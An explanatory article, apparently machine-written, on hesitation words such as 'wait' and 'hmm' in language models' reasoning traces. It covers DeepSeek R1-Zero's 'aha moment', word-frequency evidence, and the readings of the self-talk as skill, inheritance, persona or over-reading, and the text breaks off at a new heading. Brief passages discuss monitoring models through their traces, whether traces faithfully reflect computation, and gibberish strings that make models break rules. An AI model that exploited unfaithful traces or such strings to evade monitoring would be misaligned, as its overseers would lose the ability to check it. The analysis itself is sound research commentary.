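# Hesitation words and self-talk in the reasoning traces of language models

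## What the self-talk looks like and how it came to notice

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a working text, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The trace can run from a few lines to many pages, and in many models it reads like a person thinking aloud. It contains hesitation markers, which are words such as "wait", "hmm" and "hold on" that make the writer seem to pause, doubt or change course. The self-talk register is the whole informal manner around these words, including the first person, asides and exclamations. Researchers and readers disagree about whether this style is a skill that models develop in training, a habit inherited from human text, something like a personality, or a pattern that people read too much into.

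### A trace next to its answer

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) includes a short example from DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The problem, taken from a collection of school arithmetic questions, is to find how many bolts of fibre a robe needs in total if it takes two bolts of blue and half as much white.

| | Reasoning trace | Final answer |
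|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Okay, so I've got this math problem here", then "Hmm", then "I'm not super confident with these kinds of problems" | Restates the two quantities |
| Working | Half of 2 is 1, so 2 blue and 1 white make 3 | The same sum in three numbered lines |
| Checking | "Wait, let me make sure I'm not making a mistake here"; "But, hold on, let me think again"; "Alternatively, could it be" half of the total? | None |
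| Close | "I think I'm confident now", and the total again | The total |

The trace has the right total by the end of its first pass. After "Wait", the model only rereads the words "half that much", tries other things they might refer to, and gets 3 each time. Marjanović and colleagues call this kind of repeated reconsideration rumination.

Besides the hesitation markers, the trace uses "I" and "let me" almost throughout. It includes interjections such as "okay", "alright" and "yeah", which add nothing to the arithmetic, and questions followed by their answers. The writer's stated confidence is low at the start and high at the end, although the sum is equally easy throughout. The final answer has none of these features. DeepSeek designed part of this contrast. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025), the company describes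 rewriting R1's training traces in a conversational style, while its prompt for the final solutions rules out colloquial language.

This chatty tone also appears outside mathematics. One of DeepSeek's training examples for R1 is a request for a short poem whose last line is about tentacles. The trace opens with "Okay", has a "Hmm" by the second sentence, and then plans a rhyme scheme in the same tone.

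Marjanović and colleagues divided 400 R1 traces, 100 from each of four kinds of task, into stages. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the stages using rules and examples the researchers had written, and the researchers inspected the labels. A typical trace restates the problem, works through to an interim answer, reconsiders that answer any number of times, and then settles on a final answer. Openings such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" belong to the reconsideration stage. The restating and settling stages were each about the same length across tasks, so most of the difference in length between traces came from reconsideration.

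Going back does not always help. In another trace from Marjanović and colleagues, R1 is asked how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, want to sit together. R1 first treats the three as a block and gets 720, which is correct. The trace then continues with "Alternatively", fixes Pierre in his seat with one friend on either side, and gets 240. This method counts only the seatings with Pierre in the middle of the three, which are a third of the total. The printed passages contain no mention of this error. R1 compares 720 with 240 over many cycles, and in the twentieth it gets 480.

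### Earlier traces: o1 and QwQ

Public traces contained this kind of writing before R1. *Learning to reason with LLMs*, OpenAI's announcement of o1 on 12 September 2024, showed traces from a preview version on eight problems. The trace for a cipher puzzle has lines containing only "Hmm." or "No.", and long runs of sentences that begin "Alternatively, perhaps".

*What does O1's Thought Look Like?*, by the university research group GAIR, lists the most common words and phrases in the eight traces. GAIR counted 13 instances of "Wait" in the cipher trace's 8,915 tokens and 14 in the mathematics trace's 18,751. (A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which a language model takes in and produces text.) Because traces differ so much in length, it helps to compare their marker rates, the number of instances per 1,000 tokens, which are about 1.5 and 0.7 here. "Therefore" and "But" were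 much more common than "Wait" in the mathematics trace, occurring 48 and 42 times. The counts are rough. GAIR's list for the science trace, a chemistry problem, has no "Wait", although the trace contains at least three.

GAIR took "wait" and "alternatively" as signs that the model can reflect and correct itself. A frequency table cannot establish that, because the counts could be the same if the words had no effect on the model's reasoning. OpenAI likewise said that training taught o1 to recognise and correct its mistakes, but it did not publish the training method and gave users a summary instead of the trace.

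Two months later Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that anyone could download and run. Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, describes asking it how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". The reply was long and correct. Near the end, the model wrote "Wait, but maybe I miscounted", spelled the word out letter by letter, and gave the count as "definitely" three. This self-talk was in the reply itself, with no tidy answer after it. The model card, Qwen's *QwQ-32B-Preview*, warned that the model might switch languages unexpectedly or repeat its reasoning without reaching a conclusion.

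Qwen's launch post credits the model with "genuine wonder and doubt" and with questioning its own assumptions. The forum post *New o1-like model QwQ beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only 32B* reproduces this passage, and Willison quotes another that compares the model to a student who grows wiser by examining mistakes. The idea that the hesitations express a character therefore goes back to at least one developer's description of its own model.

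### How a model comes to write this way

Outsiders could not tell from o1 or QwQ where the register came from. DeepSeek's account of R1 looked more promising because it described a model whose training included no example traces.

Every model discussed here begins as a base model, which the developer trains on an enormous body of text only to predict the next token. A base model continues whatever text it receives in a plausible way. If the text opens like a forum thread, the continuation will probably look like one too, including the hesitations. Some developers add a late stage called mid-training, which applies the same prediction task to selected data, often with a good deal of mathematics and sometimes with reasoning traces.

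After that, developers usually use supervised fine-tuning, in which they give the model questions paired with good responses and train it to reproduce the responses token by token. When the responses contain reasoning traces, usually from another model, this is called trace fine-tuning, or distillation. DeepSeek used it to make six smaller models from R1's output. A model trained on traces full of "wait" will also write "wait", whether or not the word contributes to the reasoning.

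In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts at a problem instead of copying finished responses. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes high-scoring ones more likely in future. For mathematics, the score can simply be 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 if it does not. Developers commonly fine-tune a model first and then apply reinforcement learning. Zero-RL skips the fine-tuning and applies reinforcement learning directly to a base model.

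If hesitation markers become more common during a zero-RL run, the model cannot be copying them from reasoning traces that the developer supplied for it to imitate. It may still be drawing on habits the base model already had.

### The R1-Zero run

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's technical report, describes the training of its zero-RL model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. According to the *Nature* supplement, this data came from web pages and e-books, with a cutoff of July 2024. OpenAI published its o1 traces two months after the cutoff, so the base model cannot have learned the word "wait" from them.

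DeepSeek wrapped each problem in a short template describing a conversation in which an assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then answers, with one pair of tags around the reasoning and another around the answer. DeepSeek says it limited its constraints to this structure to observe the model's natural development. That is a fair description of the scoring, but the template is not quite neutral, because it gives a text predictor a scene to continue in which someone is thinking.

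The reward had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer was right. A program checked this by comparing the answer with a reference or, for code, by running test cases. The format reward depended on whether the model put its reasoning inside the designated tags. Neither part directly rewarded reflection, checking or the use of any particular word.

In each training step the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 attempts at each. The procedure then compared every attempt with the other 15 at the same question. If r is the reward of one attempt, its advantage is

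A = (r − average reward of the 16) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format and 4 reach the right answer. The 4 correct attempts each get an advantage of about 1.7, and the 12 wrong ones each get about −0.6. The update raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest, within limits that keep any single change small.

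Each attempt gets a single advantage, so a "wait" in a correct attempt is reinforced as much as the algebra around it. Over many attempts, words that help will appear more often in the correct ones and become more likely on balance. Words that neither help nor hurt get no consistent push in either direction, and the reward has no length penalty to remove them. A hesitation marker can therefore survive this kind of training without contributing anything, and a rise in its frequency at most suggests that it helps.

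DeepSeek ran the procedure for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, the share of correct answers rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The share reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the majority answer of 16 attempts. The average response also grew steadily longer.

The resulting traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To build R1 itself, DeepSeek fine-tuned on a few thousand rewritten traces, ran more reinforcement learning, started again from the base model with about 800,000 examples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. Marjanović and colleagues therefore warn that R1's human-sounding patterns may be due in good part to how the data was selected and corrected. The robe trace comes from R1, so it is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning does alone, which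 has to be studied in R1-Zero.

### Counting "wait"

Part of DeepSeek's evidence that R1-Zero had learned to reflect is a word count. Three people each listed words that indicate reflection, then merged their lists into one of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". According to the *Nature* supplement, the count of these words gradually rose 5- to 7-fold during training.

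"Wait" followed a different pattern from the list as a whole. It was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek concluded that the model learns different forms of reflection at specific stages of its development. *DeepSeek-R1* calls the sudden increase in "wait" an "aha moment" and presents it as a clear sign that the model's reasoning had changed.

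The counts are limited evidence, partly because the responses also grew longer. DeepSeek reports the number of occurrences and states no correction for length. If a response becomes six times as long and the share of reflective words in it stays the same, the count still rises six-fold. The number of reflective words per thousand words would show whether they became more frequent, but DeepSeek does not report it.

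Another problem is that some of the ten words DeepSeek counted are common in text that involves no reflection. "But" and "however" appear throughout ordinary English prose, and mathematicians routinely "evaluate" integrals and estimate "error". "Wait" is a better indicator, but it accounts for a small part of the total. The scale of DeepSeek's graph for all ten words runs to 14,000, and the scale for "wait" runs to 1,400.

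DeepSeek cut off every attempt at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, when it raised the limit to 65,536. *DeepSeek-R1* states that both response length and performance jumped at that point as a result. The spike in "wait" begins in the same stretch of training. The model may have reached a new stage of learning by then, or it may simply have had more room. An attempt that backtracks several times is long, and an attempt that hits the limit before stating an answer gets no reward for accuracy. Doubling the limit would let some of those attempts finish and be rewarded, and training would then favour more like them.

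The model already used "wait" occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, so the larger limit did not introduce the habit, but it might have caused the spike. The published counts cannot show whether it did, but a second run with a constant limit could.

### The printed "aha moment"

DeepSeek also uses the name "aha moment" for a trace from an intermediate version of R1-Zero, and *DeepSeek-R1* prints a short excerpt of that trace. According to the caption, the model "learns to rethink using an anthropomorphic tone", and this was an aha moment for the researchers too.

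The problem is to find, for a number a greater than 1, the sum of the real solutions of

√(a − √(a + x)) = x

The trace squares both sides, isolates the remaining root and squares again. It arrives at

x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0

This is correct. An equation of the fourth degree looks forbidding, but this one is only of the second degree in a, and solving it for a gives either a = x² + x + 1 or a = x² − x. In other words, the equation factors:

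(x² + x + 1 − a)(x² − x − a) = 0

What remains is to throw out false solutions, since squaring can introduce them. The number x equals a square root, so it cannot be negative. After the first squaring, a − x² also equals a square root, so it cannot be negative either. If x² − x − a = 0, then a − x² = −x, which is negative unless x is 0, and x = 0 would make a equal to 0. That factor contributes nothing. If x² + x + 1 − a = 0, then a − x² = x + 1, which causes no trouble, and the only root of this factor that is not negative is

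x = (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2

There is one real solution, so this is also the sum. For a = 3 it gives x = 1, and indeed √(3 − √4) = 1.

In the trace as DeepSeek prints it, the model reaches the correct fourth-degree equation. Some lines are missing after that, and the text resumes with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The model then suggests going over the solution step by step. It writes out the original equation again, squares both sides as before, and is about to square a second time when the printed text breaks off.

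The visible work before the exclamation contains no error, and the visible work after it repeats a step that was already right. The missing lines may well contain a mistake, since one is easy to make here. The fourth-degree equation has no x³ term, so its four roots add up to zero, and anyone who forgets to discard the false solutions will be tempted to answer 0. If the model had done that, the "wait" would mark the point where it caught a real error. It is equally possible that the trace went over sound work for no reason, as R1 did with the robe. DeepSeek prints neither the missing lines nor the final answer, so the only evidence of an insight is the exclamation itself.

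### Which models still show raw traces

Studying hesitation markers requires the trace as the model wrote it, which is now hard to get for the leading commercial models.

In its 2024 announcement of o1, OpenAI explained why it hid the model's reasoning trace from users. It argued that a hidden trace could help people monitor a model, for example for signs that it was manipulating a user. This required an unaltered trace, so OpenAI would not train it to comply with policies or please users, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered result. The company also cited competitive advantage and user experience.

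OpenAI has kept this policy. Its developer documentation *Reasoning models*, which in mid-2026 recommended the model GPT-5.5, states that developers cannot see the raw reasoning but can ask for a summary. The evidence is weaker for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. Vercel, a company that sells access to many developers' models, mentions a summary option in documentation that uses Astra as its example, which suggests that the same policy applies.

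Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is stricter still. According to *Thinking*, its documentation of late 2026, no setting returns the raw trace, but customers can get a summary written by a different model. Recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, provide the summary only on request. Some of these models may also refuse to reproduce their reasoning in the answer.

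The style of a summary can differ from that of the reasoning trace behind it. OpenAI's documentation gives a sample summary for a question about the capital of France, with a bold title, the phrase "I'm looking at a straightforward question", and a remark that a hint of the city's charm might be nice. Anthropic's sample, for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, begins "Use Euclidean algorithm" and lists three divisions and a result. Neither contains a "wait" or a "hmm", but the traces behind them might, and the trace behind OpenAI's sample may not have the same pleasant manner. A reader who finds a commercial model's thinking calm or charming may be responding to the summariser's style.

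The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone who runs the model on their own machine can read every token it produces. Examples include DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells companies that host the model to return the raw trace by default, but notes that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer this for the time being. Research on the register relies heavily on open models because their traces are readable, and the findings may not carry over to Claude or GPT-5.5. Open models also differ from one another. Marjanović and colleagues found that Qwen3 reasoned in much the same pattern as R1 on mathematics problems, while gpt-oss reasoned in a very different one.

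## Four readings of the self-talk

Researchers explain the self-talk in four ways, and they are often answering different questions. DeepSeek wanted to know what reinforcement learning can teach a model. Others asked where the words came from, whose voice the trace has, or whether a reader should take the words at face value. The four explanations conflict less than they seem to, but on a few points they cannot all be right.

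### A skill

DeepSeek first objects to the usual way of training a model to reason, which is to show it solutions that people wrote. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, these solutions often leave out explicit reflection and verification. A textbook proof, for example, shows the steps that worked and omits the false starts, so a model that imitates finished work gets no practice in noticing mistakes. DeepSeek adds that a model trained this way can perform no better than the people it copies.

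DeepSeek rewarded the model for its results and did not specify a method. If checking helps, this reward will make it more common without anyone telling the model to check. DeepSeek describes this as providing the right incentives instead of teaching the model how to solve a problem, and concludes that self-verification and reflection "appeared to emerge organically". On this view, the skill became visible when "wait" grew more frequent late in the R1-Zero run.

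A single word could plausibly matter because a language model writes its trace one token at a time and cannot delete anything. An early mistake stays in the text that all later lines depend on, and a confident derivation is most likely to continue in the same direction. "Wait" changes what is likely to follow, because in human writing it usually comes before doubts about what was just written. The marker could therefore help a model abandon a line of argument that it would otherwise continue.

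Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Aha Moments*, treat the human tone itself as part of the reasoning skill. They compared models trained on R1's traces with ordinary chat models of the same size. The R1-trained models tended to open sentences with words like "Wait" and "Hmm" and to use "I" rather than "we", which the researchers take to suggest greater self-awareness. They also suggest that human-like expressions can help a model organise its reflection.

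A model's use of "I" is weak evidence that it is self-aware. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero tended to write "we" or to avoid the first person. DeepSeek put R1's training traces in the first person because users find that style more intuitive and engaging. The models that Yang and colleagues studied learned their style from R1, so their use of "I" is evidence of what DeepSeek put in R1's training data.

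### An inheritance

Reinforcement learning can only score attempts that the model has written. If a model never writes "wait", no attempt containing the word can earn a reward, so the model must first get the word from another source.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, compare this with the way human languages acquire grammatical markers. A marker starts as an expression that speakers already use, then becomes more frequent, settles into a fixed position and gets shorter, as "going to" became "gonna". Kou and colleagues propose that "wait" likewise comes from the training data, and that reinforcement learning changes how often the model writes it and in what form. They followed the word through the training histories of many open models and concluded that reinforcement learning rarely introduces it. Depending on the recipe, reinforcement learning can make an existing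 "wait" much more common, leave it about as common as before, or remove it.

The self-talk in a base model's training data can come from people or from machines. Human writing contains plenty of hesitation. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that some web pages in its base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the mathematics and code in this data exposed the base model to a significant volume of reasoning traces. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that the same base model wrote "Aha" and "wait" in some of its answers before any reinforcement learning.

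So DeepSeek concedes much of the inheritance case. It even credits the pretraining data with enabling the base model to produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then select and improve. The remaining dispute is over whether reinforcement learning taught R1-Zero to recheck its work or made it do more often what the base model could already do.

### A personality

A base model can continue text in the voice of almost anyone, real or fictional. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that AI assistants get their human-like character from this ability. In their account, a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A user is then talking to something like a character in a story the model is writing. Anthropic's shorter summary, *persona selection model*,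 presents human-like behaviour as the default and says the company would not know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

On this account, the model writes its reasoning trace in character too, and "Hmm" appears where a careful, slightly anxious problem-solver would say it. R1-Zero's template invites such a character by describing an assistant that thinks. In the robe trace, R1 writes that it lacks confidence. That suits a character, but the skill reading doesn't readily explain it, because it has no obvious use in the arithmetic.

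Some researchers read a trace as several voices. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, describe it as a simulated conversation among perspectives with different personalities and expertise. *DialogueReason* (2025) attributes "Wait..." to a "reflection agent" inside the monologue. Kim and colleagues also say that the conversation improves accuracy and that rewarding accuracy brings it out, so they read the self-talk as a skill too.

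The voice may be partly the developer's work. To produce R1's conversational style, DeepSeek had people rewrite some of R1-Zero's traces, had a language model rewrite more of them following those examples, and had people check the results. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the "vivid reasoning patterns" mainly reflect heuristics the company engineered and are not a sign of human-like intelligence. This is compatible with Anthropic's view that human-like behaviour is the default, because the rewritten traces could be steering the model towards a voice it had already learned to imitate. The forum version of *the persona selection model* raises a separate, open question about how much of a model's behaviour such a character explains.

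### An over-reading

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people should stop treating these texts as thinking. They write "intermediate tokens" because they think even "reasoning trace" implies too much. They published a version of the paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

They accept that models often answer better when they produce such tokens first, and they have no objection to research on how the tokens help the model. Their target is the reader who takes the text as an account of how the model reached its answer. The argument has five main premises:

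- Training typically rewards the final answer and ignores the content of the trace. A trace can contain nonsense and still earn full marks.
- A model trained on human text will sound human in any case. People write "hmm" and "aha" while they work, and the model may be imitating what Kambhampati and colleagues, citing the psychologist Alison Gopnik, call "cultural routines".
- When a person says "aha", a sudden change has taken place inside them. A model has no such internal state, they argue, and after it writes "aha" its next computation differs from the last only because the text is one token longer.
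- In experiments, models that learned from traces with wrong or irrelevant content have still answered well.
- A trace can run for pages, and it is hard to verify. Readers look at it in places, recognise familiar phrases and assume that the rest is plausible.

Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that the tokens need not have the meaning a human reader finds in them, and that any such meaning may be a coincidence. They also make the stronger recommendation to stop assuming, or looking for, meaning for end users in these tokens. They say people who need to trust an answer should verify the answer itself. In safety-critical settings, they think it unwise to monitor models through their traces until there is more than circumstantial evidence that the traces correspond to internal computations.

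They also offer a different picture of what the tokens do, which they call speculative. Let T be a task and A some text added to it. For a given model, there may be an A that satisfies

P(the model solves T, given T + A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone)

On this picture, a reasoning model has learned to write a helpful A for each task. A need not make sense to a person. Kambhampati and colleagues point to research in which adding strings of gibberish to a request gets a model to break its rules.

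### How far the argument goes

If a model can reach correct answers after writing a meaningless trace, a correct answer doesn't prove that the trace was sound. Neither does a human-sounding style, which a model could produce by imitation alone.

The strong conclusion goes beyond the premises. Experiments with corrupted traces show what can happen when researchers design the training to produce it, but they do not establish whether a "wait" from R1 coincides with a change in the answer R1 is most likely to give. Finding that out requires examining R1 itself.

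The premise about rewards is true of R1-Zero. But the final answer depends on the text before it, so the reward still indirectly favours sound steps wherever they lead to correct answers more often than unsound steps do.

The weakest premise is that a model has no internal state of the relevant kind. For every token, a model computes large arrays of numbers called activations, and its later computations draw on the earlier ones. Kambhampati and colleagues are right that the model keeps no record independent of the text, since the same text will produce the same activations. But the activations after a faulty line of algebra may differ from those after a sound one, and that difference may make "wait" likely. One extra token can also be a large change, since "not" can be a single token and can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

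When a person says "aha", the realisation normally comes before the word, but a model may write "wait" first and then reconsider because the word is there. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so "wait" may appear in one attempt at a problem where another attempt would have carried on.

The inequality about added text leaves open the main question of whether the text helps because of what it means. Gibberish can satisfy the inequality, but so can a correct calculation written under a problem, which does help because of its meaning.

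Kambhampati and colleagues also cite R1 as a warning, saying that accuracy fell when DeepSeek fine-tuned on readable traces. DeepSeek's figures partly support this. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy fell from 77.9% for R1-Zero to 59.0% for the first fine-tuned version, a loss that DeepSeek attributes to the small fine-tuning dataset. The finished R1 reached 79.8% and still wrote in a human style. On problems from a Chinese national high-school olympiad, however, it scored 78.8% against R1-Zero's 88.1%. The later training changed much else, so these results cannot isolate the style's effect on accuracy.

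The advice to users is still sound, because thoughtful-sounding working is not a good reason to trust an answer they cannot check. DeepSeek largely agrees, and *DeepSeek-R1* warns that the first-person style "may elicit unwarranted trust from users".

### The word, the act and the inner state

People who argue about the self-talk often fail to distinguish between a word, an act and an inner state. The word is "wait", which a program can count. The act is rechecking, which means going back to an earlier step and testing it. A reader can look for rechecking in the trace, but has to judge whether a passage tests the step or only repeats it.

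The inner state is a property of the model's activations. For example, the model might favour its current answer less strongly than it did a few lines earlier. The trace does not show this directly, so researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect it from the activations. A probe cannot show whether anything like a feeling of doubt accompanies the state.

A model can write "wait" without checking anything. Kou and colleagues quote the sentence "Wait, 2 is 2/1." from a solution in which the open model OLMo-3 used "wait" 36 times. The sentence restates a number and tests nothing. Kou and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured only the word, and that a model can reflect without writing it. *Logic-RL* (2025) describes a model that was reflecting on its work and verifying it by the tenth step of training, although it never produced DeepSeek's phrase about an "aha moment".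 Finding the source of "wait" therefore does not establish how models learned to check their work.

Rechecking is also weak evidence of an inner state. R1 keeps re-examining points it has just examined with stated confidence, so Marjanović and colleagues conclude that it does not faithfully monitor its own progress the way people do when they solve problems. Rechecking does not guarantee a better result either, since *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that self-reflection in R1-Zero's answers did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

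These distinctions show where some of the inferences are weak. DeepSeek drew a conclusion about the act from word counts. Yang and colleagues inferred self-awareness, an inner state, from the choice of pronoun. Kambhampati and colleagues argue most persuasively against this second kind of inference. They reject reading "aha" as a sudden realisation, but models could still recheck their work, and rechecking could sometimes help.

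### Where the readings fit together

A word can be both inherited and useful. Children pick up "let me check" from adults, and checking still helps them. The skill and inheritance readings conflict only if someone claims that the word came only from reward for correct answers, or that a word from the training data cannot affect the answer.

Readers can just as easily read too much into a character's voice. A model can write "I'm not super confident" without any corresponding uncertainty in its activations, as an actor can play a nervous man without being nervous. A reader who correctly recognises R1's manner may still misjudge how likely R1 is to make a mistake.

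The personality and over-reading accounts lead to conflicting advice. Marks and colleagues recommend anthropomorphic reasoning about AI systems, while Kambhampati and colleagues want researchers to give it up for intermediate tokens. The advice conflicts less when the aim is to predict what a model will write rather than explain it, because someone can expect R1 to sound hesitant again without believing that its hesitations describe its computations. It still conflicts when a reader uses the stated doubts to decide how far to trust an answer.

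The table lists what we would expect to find if each reading were the main explanation. A dash means the reading implies nothing in particular.

| Question | Skill | Inheritance | Personality | Over-reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where does "wait" come from? | Reward for correct answers makes it common, perhaps even where the base model hardly used it | Human or machine-written training data; reinforcement learning alone rarely introduces it | A character that the model learned to imitate or that the developer designed | Imitation of the way people write while they work |
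| What does adding or removing it do? | Adding it can rescue a failing attempt; removing it lowers accuracy | — | Mostly changes the tone; on the several-voices version, accuracy changes too | Accuracy may change, but text without meaning could have the same effect |
| Does it track a change of mind? | Yes, it tends to appear where the model's favoured answer shifts | Only if training has tied the word to such shifts | It appears where the character would hesitate, whether or not the answer shifts | Not reliably |
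| Is it stable and distinctive? | It varies with the difficulty of the problem, and models with similar skills write alike | Models with similar training data write alike | Each model keeps a recognisable manner across different tasks | Any apparent character may be an accident of style |
| What do readers infer from it? | Where the model found a problem, often correctly | — | A consistent impression of who is "speaking" | More understanding and reliability than the model has |

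## Where the word "wait" comes from

R1-Zero may have learned to write "wait" during reinforcement learning, or the training may have built on the base model's occasional use of the word. To find out, researchers have looked for "wait" in base models, partly trained models and more than a hundred finished models.

### The model R1-Zero started from

The first groups to doubt the "aha moment" had repeated DeepSeek's experiment with other base models and found reflective phrases in their output before any reinforcement learning. For *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, researchers in Singapore tested DeepSeek-V3-Base itself on 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems for school students, with DeepSeek's R1-Zero template.

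Asked about the first 15 rows of Pascal's triangle, the base model starts a calculation, writes "awkward silence" between asterisks, and continues "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." It then gives a correct formula for the number of entries. People often put stage directions between asterisks in online chat, so this "wait" may well come from human conversation. In a trigonometry problem, the model writes "Aha!" when it finds an identity it can use.

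These examples are compatible with DeepSeek's report that "wait" was nearly absent early in training, because the two groups looked at different amounts of text. Both used the same template, so it cannot explain why their findings differ. The Singapore researchers drew eight answers to each question at each of ten temperatures, 40,000 in all. (Temperature sets how much chance enters the choice of each token, so unlikely words turn up more often at high temperatures.) R1-Zero wrote 512 answers in each training step. A word that occurs in one answer in 2,000 would turn up in about 20 of the 40,000 answers, but in only about one training step in four.

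The way of counting matters too. The Singapore researchers left "wait" out of their keyword list because it so often appeared without any reflection. They counted phrases such as "recheck" and "think again", and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as a second check. They therefore have examples of "wait" from the base model but no rate. They also counted by question, so that a question showed reflection if any of its eight answers did. If 5% of answers contain some reflection, and the answers are independent, the share of questions that count is

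1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

Reflection can look common on this measure and still be rare in any one answer.

The phrases differed between model families. "Check again" and "re-evaluate" were common in Qwen2.5, the DeepSeek models never wrote "re-evaluate", and Meta's Llama models tended to write "think again". The researchers suggest that these differences come from the pretraining data, which fits the inheritance reading.

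Their measurements also bear on DeepSeek's count of ten reflective words, which rose 5- to 7-fold but was not corrected for answer length. On the MATH questions, average length grew about eightfold from the base model to R1-Zero, from 621 to 4,965 characters for correct answers and from 1,039 to 8,206 for wrong ones. If the answers that DeepSeek counted grew as much, the ten words as a group became no more frequent per line of text, though "wait" almost certainly became more frequent because it started near zero.

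Some of the extra length may be a side effect of the training procedure. DeepSeek's method divides each attempt's update by the attempt's length, so each token in a wrong attempt of 10,000 tokens is penalised a tenth as much as one in a wrong attempt of 1,000. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that this favours long wrong answers. Its researchers removed this division and a second adjustment in a small training run, and wrong answers became much shorter. Long attempts have more room for hesitation, so this bias could help keep "wait" in use.

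### Correcting mistakes during pretraining

A model might be able to recheck its work before it has the habit of writing "wait". In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, the company Essential AI (2025) looked for this ability in OLMo-2, an open model whose developer published versions saved at many points during pretraining.

The researchers gave each version a question and a chain of reasoning that led to a wrong answer. In some tests another model had planted the error, and in others OLMo-2 had made it itself. The researchers then added "Wait," and let the model continue. In one question, the model must find the input that makes a short program produce a given output. OLMo-2 first answers by repeating the output, but after the added "Wait," it writes "I think I got it wrong" and finds a correct input.

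Essential AI tested 40 model versions on six sets of questions, or 240 combinations. The models recovered from planted errors at least once in 231 of the combinations, and from their own errors in 154. Because a set can contain thousands of questions, the trend in accuracy is better evidence than a single recovery. Accuracy rose with the amount of pretraining, with an average correlation of 0.76 between accuracy and the logarithm of the computing power used. However, the researchers counted every correct answer as reflection, even when the model never mentioned the error. A better-trained model may sometimes have ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem from scratch.

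The experimenters supplied the "Wait," themselves, so these results concern rechecking, not the source of the word. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 could correct mistakes after a supplied "Wait," but when Kou and colleagues let it write freely, it used the word only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens. Three assistant models that its developer made from it never used the word.

### One base model, two styles

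Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, compared trace fine-tuning with zero-RL on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. They collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, had R1 write one answer to each, and trained the base model to imitate all the answers, including the roughly 15% that were wrong. They compared the result with zero-RL models that other groups had made from the same base, including DAPO-32B, which its developers trained on 17,000 problems.

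Across the 2024 AIME problems, the fine-tuned model often wrote "wait" and "maybe", while DAPO-32B almost never did. On one problem, the fine-tuned model begins "Okay, so I need to find" and later writes "Hmm, that sounds a bit complicated", while DAPO-32B begins "To approach this math problem step by step" and numbers its steps. The base model wrote much like DAPO-32B. Hu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning changed the frequency of some mathematical words the base model already used, but had little effect on words the base model rarely used.

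The fine-tuned model also solved more problems correctly, 61.2% compared with 50.6%. It had learned from a stronger model's solutions, so the improvement can't be attributed to the words alone.

DAPO's developers published an answer containing "wait a moment" as an example of reflection emerging during training. Kou and colleagues found fewer than 0.01 instances of "wait" per 1,000 tokens in the released model's output and called the published answer an isolated case. Their measurements for this base model and four of its descendants, shown below, use problems from MATH-500, a standard test set drawn from MATH.

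| Model | Further training | Accuracy on MATH-500 | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 10.8% to 50.4%, depending on the prompt | Below 0.01 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL | 91.4% | Below 0.01 |
| DAPO-32B | Zero-RL | 76.4% | Below 0.01 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on R1's output | 89.5% | 3.25 |
| QwQ-32B | Undisclosed starting data, then reinforcement learning | 89.6% | 4.42 |

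Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B does as well on these MATH-500 problems as the two models that frequently write "wait", though it used the word only 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens. But MATH-500 is easy for models of this kind. On the 2024 AIME, Hu and colleagues measured a score of 41.9% for Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, well below that of their fine-tuned model.

### Eighteen zero-RL runs

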